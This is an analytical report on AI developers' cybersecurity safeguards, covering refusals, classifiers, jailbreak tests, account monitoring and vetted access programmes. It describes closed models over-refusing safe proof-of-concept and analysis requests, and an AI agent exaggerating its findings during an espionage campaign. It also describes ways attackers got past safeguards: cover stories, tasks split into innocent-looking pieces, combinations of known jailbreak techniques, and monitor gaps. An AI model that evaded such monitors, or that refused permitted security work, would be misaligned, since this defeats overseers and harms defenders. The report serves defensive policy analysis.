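The table applies a simple version of each approach. The topic rule allows security education but bans exploits, intrusion and malware. The intent rule accepts the user's stated intent. The content rule is the framework's middle decision tree. The framework's experts didn't rate these requests, so the ratings behind that column are estimates.

| Request | Topic rule | Intent rule | Content rule |
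|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a published flaw | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Write a proof of concept for one's own product | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Scan a stranger's network for weaknesses | Refuse | Refuse, unless the user claims permission | Allow |
| Analyse captured malware | Refuse | Allow | Allow |

The rules agree only on the published flaw.

The topic rule is wrong for captured malware. The attacker already has the program, so an analysis adds almost nothing to an attack and can help defenders detect the next one. Even the strictest tree would probably allow the analysis. Anthropic warns, however, that its safeguards may interrupt malware analysis by users it hasn't vetted.

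The proof of concept is harder to judge. The intent rule allows it because the user claims to own the product. Under the content rule, its contribution is meaningful and its risk is medium, but its benefit is only moderate because it concerns a single flaw. Only the permissive tree would allow that combination. Caution is reasonable because a proof of concept can already be most of an attack, as the DeepSeek experiment by Saebo and colleagues showed. Anthropic's usage policy supports the owner's request, yet its safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked exploit development by default, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Anthropic does tell customers in the policy that being blocked doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules. A model could also explain the flaw and write the patch without providing the proof of concept.

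The network scan shows the weakness of judging content alone. A basic scan is simple, does little direct harm, and looks the same whether or not the user owns the network, so the content rule allows a stranger to do what Anthropic's policy plainly forbids. The intent rule stops only strangers who admit the network isn't theirs, and the topic rule stops both strangers and the owner.

Refusing to scan a server does little to protect it if the user can run a free scanning tool instead. The decision matters more when an agent could go straight from the scan to an attack. In that case, the agent can ask for better evidence of permission than the user's word. It could have the user place a secret code on the server, as companies that issue website certificates already do. An owner could do this in minutes, and so could a hired tester with the client's help. For a bug bounty hunter, the agent could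 read the company's published rules and stay within their scope.

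## Enforcing the rules through refusals, classifiers and account monitoring

A developer enforces its usage policy in several layers. It trains the model to refuse forbidden requests and runs classifiers, separate detectors that inspect a conversation and can block it. It can also apply stricter settings to accounts that look risky. Afterwards, staff and automated systems review activity across conversations, and the developer can ban an account or report it to the authorities.

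Every layer makes mistakes, so developers rely on one to catch what another misses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "defense in depth".

### Trained refusals

OpenAI trains its models on examples of forbidden requests, including jailbreaks. Since GPT-5.5, it has also trained models in simulated working environments, some based on records of real cyber use, because an agent that can run commands has to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

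The 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra measures only the model's own refusals, because OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the public product.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59%, probably favours Astra. Both figures likely come from OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which were produced by AI attackers told to defeat the company's earlier models. OpenAI therefore expected those models to do badly. It took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in Astra's training, to check that Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise familiar tricks. This is a sensible control, but Astra still had an advantage because the prompts weren't written to defeat it.

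### Ten attempts at a jailbreak

An attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.915^10, or about 41%, so the attacker has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. At Sol's refusal rate, that chance would be over 99%.

The 59% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which may not be true. The 91.5% is an average over many prompts, and some may work far more often than others. If each prompt either always worked or never did, sending the same one ten times would be no better than sending it once, and the chance of success would stay at 8.5%. But an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 59%.

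In OpenAI's other jailbreak test, an automated attacker reads the model's replies and changes its approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

If a classifier independently blocked 90% of the harmful answers that get past the model's training, each attempt would have a 0.85% chance of success, and ten attempts would have about an 8% chance of at least one success. The classifier would help much less if the tricks that got past the model usually got past the classifier too. In biology, OpenAI trains the two separately to make such shared failures less likely.

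### Classifiers on text and on internal activity

OpenAI checks every conversation with Astra in two stages. First, fast classifiers look for content about cybersecurity or biology. Some of them use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If any classifier flags the conversation, a slower model trained to apply OpenAI's policy classifies the kind of help the response would give and blocks it if the risk is high.

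In higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers can also interrupt an answer while Astra is writing it. The user sees the text pause while another check runs, and the answer ends there if the content is judged harmful. Otherwise it continues. A user can reword a request to disguise it but probably has less control over the model's activations. Activation patterns differ between models, however, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

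The classifiers enforce a stricter rule than the one the model is trained to follow. They block large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits, unless the user belongs to OpenAI's vetted-access programme.

OpenAI runs a separate monitor for harmful actions that the user never asked for, such as an agent deleting data without permission. The monitor works alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that damage may occur first. Some requests through OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can't connect them into one sequence or stop the agent automatically.

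### Why most flags are false

Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would produce 90 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged requests would be malicious.

A second check helps. If it cleared 95% of the false flags and kept 90% of the correct ones, about 250 honest requests and 81 malicious ones would stay flagged, so roughly one flag in four would be correct. But the system would miss 19 malicious requests instead of 10.

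False flags also accumulate on busy accounts. At the same 0.5% rate, an engineer who sent 1,000 legitimate requests would get five false flags on average. Someone who works in security would probably get more, because most false flags fall on requests that resemble attacks. A developer that banned every account after five flags would therefore ban many defenders.

The filters can also affect other customers. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, as well as long-running agents.

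### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers sent flagged cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Security researchers complained almost immediately. One wrote that "even asking for a code review" set off the safeguards, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). But another, Suiche, of the AI security start-up Tolmo, thought it better to block too much at launch and relax the rules later.

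Anthropic had expected complaints. It deliberately sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look clearly safe, which means blocking some that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and it made Fable 5's much larger than any earlier model's so that it could release the model's other abilities without waiting for more precise classifiers. Anthropic later gave the same reason for the broad biology classifier it launched with the model.

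After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories that the cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of industrial equipment, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block |
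| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistakes |

The rule for finding vulnerabilities is reasonable in principle, since blocking Fable 5 does little good if an attacker can get the same answer from another model. But it is hard to apply, because when a user asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in a program, nobody yet knows whether the program contains an easy flaw, a hard one or none. The classifiers can also inspect the answer, but they would still have to determine whether another model could have found the same flaw.

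Anthropic and its critics disagree about how often the filters interfere with users' work. Anthropic says a request goes to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took 5% to be the false-alarm rate and reported far more false alarms in testing. Even the term "CVE", the standard label for a published vulnerability, often triggered the switch.

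Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic's figure covers all sessions, most of which probably have nothing to do with security. If 4% of sessions concerned security and the filters interrupted every one of them, the overall rate would still be under 5%. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing a separate rate for security work.

How much defenders lose depends on the task. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tested the less restricted Mythos on its own code. The model wrote proof-of-concept code to show which flaws an attacker could exploit. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block exploit development, so a company without special access would have to use a weaker model for much of this work.

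Users can at least see when the switch happens. Defenders need to know which model answered, because a weaker model's failure to find a flaw is weaker evidence that the code is safe. Anthropic at first hid a different set of Fable 5's safeguards, those for research on building advanced language models. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to perfect because users can probe them, but admitted that hiding them had been "the wrong tradeoff".

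### Anthropic's response to a bypass

Anthropic's first major change after the launch was to make the filters stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Their report led the US government to restrict the model, and Anthropic took it offline from 12 June until 1 July.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and exposed none of the model's unusual abilities.

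Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so it doesn't measure how well the filters would resist a new one.

The change may have been necessary to get Fable 5 back online. But if Anthropic's tests were right, it inconvenienced programmers to block help that an attacker could easily get elsewhere. The company says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms.

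### Where ten models draw the line

The CyberDualEval tests show how these safeguards treated the same security tasks in November 2026. Saebo and colleagues asked each of ten models for an analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit for each of 430 vulnerable programs. They counted every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky.

Proofs of concept could be safe or risky, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving it. At level 1, the code only shows that the flaw is real. At level 4, it achieves the attack or needs only trivial changes to do so. In its main results, the team treated levels 1 and 2 as safe, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

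Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. They also refused every proof of concept at levels 1 and 2, treating a harmless crash the same as most of an attack. Saebo and colleagues compare this with a crude rule that allows all analysis and refuses everything else. Astra's responses matched this rule except that it refused five analyses. OpenAI's own tests similarly found that Astra, at its ordinary access level, completed only 2.4% of requests for proofs of concept.

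Claude Opus 5.5 was the most restrictive model. It helped with 37.6% of the safe requests. It helped only with analyses, in which it had to find and explain a flaw, and it refused almost half of those. The refusal rate somewhat overstates the loss to users, because the team recorded a refusal and stopped when Anthropic's filter passed a request to an older model. A real user might have got a useful answer from that model.

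The two closed models that helped with some risky requests didn't separate them well from safer ones either. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safer proofs of concept and 13% of the riskier ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the safer ones and 76% of the riskier ones. Opus 4.8 also completed 21.6% of the risky tasks whose results the team could check. Rerouting flagged requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic did, therefore limits the help an attacker gets but doesn't always prevent it.

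No model could match all the experts perfectly, because any two of them agreed on which side of the line a proof of concept fell only 82% of the time. This disagreement excuses some mistakes near the line, but it doesn't justify refusing everything on both sides of it.

Filters run by the provider accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so most of the over-blocking came from the filters, which a developer can adjust without retraining the model. The figure doesn't show that the trained refusals are weak, because a filter often stopped the request before the model could respond.

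Filters can also act too late. Astra refused immediately in 863 of 865 cases, but Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal. A developer that counts only refusals would record as successes 12 cases in which Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace before the refusal.

### The cost of defeating the safeguards

A model that reliably refuses forbidden requests when they are worded plainly may still comply when a user tries a jailbreak. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without new effort for each.

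In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. In July 2026, they tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations chosen by experts. They counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosives.

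| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials | In 500 expert-guided trials | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The prices cover all five areas together, so $58 isn't the price of a cyber jailbreak specifically, or of a successful cyberattack. The ranking of the models is more useful than the exact prices, because Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the prices but not the ranking.

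The results show that Fable 5 and Sol resist common attacks. The team left out methods that adapt to a particular model by studying its responses, though a skilled and patient attacker would probably use them. It therefore presents the test as a minimum standard, not as proof that a model is secure. Failing it shows that the developer has neglected defences that its competitors already use.

Large differences between developers' safeguards weaken all of them, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. Newer models aren't always better protected. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

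OpenAI tested Astra with stronger attacks, using automated attackers that could read the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't see. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end processors. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing firms then found no jailbreaks serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI still considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them hard to find.

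Developers also disagree about how serious a jailbreak is, as the dispute over Amazon's report showed. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it adds more to what attackers can do with their existing tools, works on more kinds of task, needs less effort to turn into an attack, or is easier to discover. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it.

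A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they didn't already have is rated zero, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

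This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but the score depends on other companies' safeguards. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models get lower severity scores, even though the victims of an attack are no better off.

### Stricter treatment of risky accounts

An attacker can split an operation among many conversations, so OpenAI assesses accounts as well as individual requests. Repeated attempts to chain exploits, for example, can push an account over a risk threshold and lead to a closer automated review and sometimes a review by staff.

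OpenAI can then switch Astra to a more cautious mode for that account. In this mode, the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally allow, and the monitoring systems examine more of the account's activity together. OpenAI can also restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account.

The cautious mode is a useful step between ignoring a suspicion and banning a customer. If the suspicion is wrong, the customer loses help with security work but can still use the model for everything else. But defenders are the customers most likely to be wrongly suspected, and they need that help most. OpenAI admits that account-level enforcement is coarse. Attackers can also get around it by opening new accounts or taking over trusted ones, and OpenAI lists both compromised accounts and work spread over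 several accounts as threats.

Developers need records of conversations to review them afterwards. According to Forrester, Anthropic made 30 days of data retention mandatory for all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Investigators can search this data, but a company that uses the models on confidential code has to leave a copy with Anthropic temporarily. OpenAI has kept its promise to some customers not to retain their data, so it can't always give them a detailed explanation when its monitor for unauthorised actions stops an agent.

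### The Chinese espionage campaign

The GTG-1002 campaign shows that an operation can get past the early layers of safeguards. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

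According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Their software gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

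The cover story kept Claude's trained refusals from triggering, and individual requests contained little for checks to flag. Anthropic noticed the campaign only because it went on for so long. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and the authorities. It hasn't said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers operated before anyone noticed.

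Monitoring for speed might have exposed the attackers sooner, because at the peak Claude was carrying out several operations per second, far faster than any person could. But legitimate automated testing is fast too, so a rule based on speed alone would produce many false alarms. Anthropic responded to the attacks by improving its cyber classifiers and starting work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

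Other investigators can't easily check this account. Anthropic didn't name the victims, and its report contains no technical indicators that companies could look for in their own records, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. The estimate of 80 to 90% depends on how one counts the work, since people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

Anthropic included evidence that makes its model look less capable. Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which probably slowed them down.

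### Banned accounts and later threat reports

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but included only those it knew enough about to match their behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The sample therefore probably overrepresents people who did a lot before Anthropic stopped them, and it is a poor guide to how common misuse is.

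Misuse continued after the earlier espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters.

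Anthropic concluded from such cases that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills. The cases show that people without those skills can carry out such attacks, but not how often they do. WDBO reports that the company described the cases as its most notable and novel findings rather than typical misuse.

Threat reports also cover only the attackers a developer caught. A rise in bans could reflect better detection, more misuse or more customers. To estimate what it misses, a developer could hire testers to run simulated attacks from ordinary accounts without warning its monitoring staff. It could then publish the share of attacks the staff caught and how far each of those had progressed before it was caught.

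## Choosing who gets access

Filters that stop attackers also stop many defenders, so developers have begun to give different people different versions of the same model. A developer can keep a model inside the company, share it with chosen partners, let security professionals apply for it, release it to everyone with safeguards, or publish its weights for anyone to download.

### From internal use to open weights

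Keeping a model inside the company prevents misuse by customers, though not the kind of escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The developer can still help defenders by searching other people's software for flaws. OpenAI does this for free for open-source code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. But a developer's staff can check only a small share of the world's software, and they can't see private code, such as a bank's.

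If the developer shares the model only with chosen partners, it can start with the makers of widely used software, whose fixes protect everyone who installs them. It can also check each partner's security before granting access. The disadvantage is that everyone else goes without the model, including organisations the developer has never heard of.

An application process can reach those organisations because defenders apply on their own initiative. The developer then has to tell honest applicants from dishonest ones, possibly among thousands of people.

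General release with safeguards gives everyone the model's benefits outside cybersecurity without any paperwork. But the model refuses to help defenders with much of their work, and a skilled attacker may still find a jailbreak.

Open weights give users the most freedom. Users can run the model privately, adapt it, spend less, and rely on a model that no provider can change or withdraw. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to defend itself in July. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports.

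Developers can also share a model's results without giving customers direct access to the model. Since August, Anthropic has run Claude Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. The customer receives a list of flaws but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs with direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a list of unpatched flaws would still be valuable to someone who uploaded stolen code.

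### The case for differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, uses the term "differential access" for shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends that developers promote lower-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny access by default to capabilities on the level of a state's hackers, with exceptions for a few defenders.

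IAPS recommends choosing which defenders get access based on how much others depend on them and how securely they can use the model. These criteria can conflict. For example, a small water company may be vital to its town but have no security staff.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt explain in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* why defenders need a head start. Attackers have a direct financial or strategic reason to adopt new tools and face few obstacles, while many defenders lack the money or expertise to do so. If both sides got a model on the same day, attackers would probably use it sooner.

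A head start only helps defenders who use it, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt criticise developers for concentrating on access. Hospitals and utilities run their systems day and night, so they can't install every patch. They may need other protection, such as isolating a vulnerable machine from the network. Their memo also puts the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models, which is a lot for an organisation with thousands of machines to check.

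Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate access for its agencies and infrastructure operators. They argue that the government, unlike developers, knows from classified intelligence which systems are under threat.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave about 50 organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said it eventually wanted to release models of this class widely, once new safeguards were in place (Fortune, 2026).

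Most of the first partners were American companies. They included Apple and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which train competing models. Axios reported that other organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

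This criterion favours the makers of widely used software over the organisations that run it. A regional hospital probably wouldn't qualify, even though an attack on it could kill people, but it would benefit when its suppliers fixed their products. Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to AFP's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check how well it applied the criterion.

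In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company had moved from a handful of users to everyone. However, Fable 5's filters blocked a lot of security work, which makes the two decisions more consistent than they seem.

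### Where access to Mythos stands now

Anthropic previously also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models but no access to Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic combined the program with Glasswing (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Security professionals can now apply for Mythos at any of three levels.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
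|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

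Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use. Anthropic reviews other applicants for that level together with the US government.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of how much the access levels differ in practice. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the ten multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, five times each. With ordinary safeguards, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

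Defense Access therefore gives limited help with a long attack, which is reasonable for people who investigate incidents. At the Red Team level, Anthropic depends much more on vetting users well and noticing if one of them misuses the model.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version, Mythos 5.2, is the same model as the public Fable 5.2, so successful applicants get looser safeguards rather than a more capable model. That page says access is for vetted organisations, but according to the programme's help page, individuals can also apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can now apply for a successor to the model that Anthropic gave to about 50 organisations in April, though much offensive work is blocked.

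### OpenAI's path to Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI first granted access through applications. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosened safeguards for users who had verified their identity and purpose. In late April it opened the programme to vetted government bodies at every level. In May, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”*, OpenAI introduced Daybreak, with three levels of access to GPT-5.5: the default, Trusted Access, and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber.

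On 10 August, OpenAI replaced these levels with Daybreak Blue, for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks and advanced research. Blue removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, so Blue made almost no difference for this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test doesn't cover the malware analysis and code review that Blue is meant for, and a similar figure for those tasks would be more useful to defenders.

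On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that it also rated Critical, to selected Red customers. It plans to give all Red customers access, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Daybreak's help page listed these combinations at the end of November.

| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
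| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
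| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue customers thus have to choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one that treats them like any other user.

### A hospital's application

If a hospital's security team found a suspicious program on a nurse's computer and wanted a model to help analyse it, Blue would be the obvious choice.

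Any member of the team can start the application, but an administrator of the hospital's OpenAI account has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the hospital, its security skills, its planned work and the workspace it will use, and may ask for proof of its identity. OpenAI warns that no contract or purchase guarantees approval.

After OpenAI approves the hospital, the workspace owner still has to turn Blue on for the security team and should leave it off for everyone else. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the analyst then has to turn on a setting that is off by default. An analyst who forgets will get the usual refusals and may think the approval has failed.

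Restricting access to named staff probably does more for security than the switch does, because a thief who steals a receptionist's password gets no extra help from the model. A thief who steals the analyst's account can still turn the switch on.

The analyst can now study the program using GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. If she selects GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard safeguards apply even with the switch on. The hospital may test only systems that it owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. If it also runs a chatbot for patients, it can't use Daybreak in it. OpenAI's data retention still applies after approval, so the team should settle how to handle retention before it uploads anything containing patient records.

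The team may next want to know whether an intruder could get from the nurse's computer to the patient monitors. Proving this could require a working exploit, which Blue is unlikely to provide. The hospital could apply for Red, but hiring a firm that already has Red access may be easier. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which approved security companies use the models for customers, who get the results but not access to the models.

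The hospital could also apply to Anthropic for Defense Access. It would have to confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. Anthropic would then give it Mythos 5.2 with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. This is an advantage over Blue, which leaves the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models unchanged.

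### Who should decide

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about access in the spring. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that the company didn't think it alone should determine "who gets access to our tools". She wanted to help everyone who needs cyber defence, and "not just reserve it for the Fortune 50". Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that Anthropic argued a slower, more cautious approach would help slow an arms race with hackers.

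Anthropic wrote in June that it was working towards general access as quickly as it could, but that safeguards both strong and precise enough were "a major challenge". OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, but called "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders" crucial.

Much of the disagreement is over how soon attackers will get the same abilities elsewhere. A developer that admits thousands of users is creating most of the danger itself if attackers would otherwise need years to get them. But if they would need only months, defenders who are still waiting for approval lose much of their head start.

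Events since April mostly support OpenAI's case for speed. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close on cyber benchmarks within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement. Most defenders couldn't apply for Mythos until October. Anthropic's caution still made sense at the start, because nobody knew how well the safeguards or vetting would work, and because its partners were fixing software that other people use.

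OpenAI's own practice fits Baker's principle less well. The company reviews every application and chose the first customers for GPT-6 Cyber itself, although Baker said it would take guidance from the White House. Anthropic involves the government in its most sensitive approvals but otherwise decides alone, and it can withdraw access at its "sole discretion". Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too.

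The two programmes now look much alike, with quick approval for defensive work and slower checks for offensive work. Both companies also have a commercial reason to favour this arrangement. Axios noted in June that selective access lets the companies sell their most powerful models without releasing them to the public, while both were considering stock market listings.

Google DeepMind takes the same approach with its Fairwind Program for trusted partners. Such a programme protects less if the company's public models are easy to jailbreak, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in FAR.AI's tests.

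### Outsiders with access to Mythos

About two weeks after Glasswing began, it emerged that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

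Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a group had gained unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. The case is worrying because the group needed no sophisticated hacking. Limiting access to a few partners offers little protection if someone can reach the model with a contractor's account and a good guess.

Each additional organisation with access gives attackers another possible way to reach the model. If every partner had a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker into its account, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. A developer with thousands of customers should expect that attackers will get into some accounts, and should plan for it.

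The simplest protection is to make stolen credentials stop working quickly. An API key stolen from a customer at Anthropic's Defense Access level works for at most seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys at that level and will require login methods that resist phishing. Red Team customers already have to turn API keys off. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and by default it accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks.

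These controls don't help against an employee who misuses a legitimate account or an intruder who has taken over the employee's computer. To detect either, the developer has to look at what the account does, for instance whether it has begun testing systems unrelated to the employer. Anthropic requires customers in its programme to let it retain data for this purpose, except for some that already had an exemption. It plans to cover those customers with monitoring that runs on data in their own storage.

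### Defenders left out

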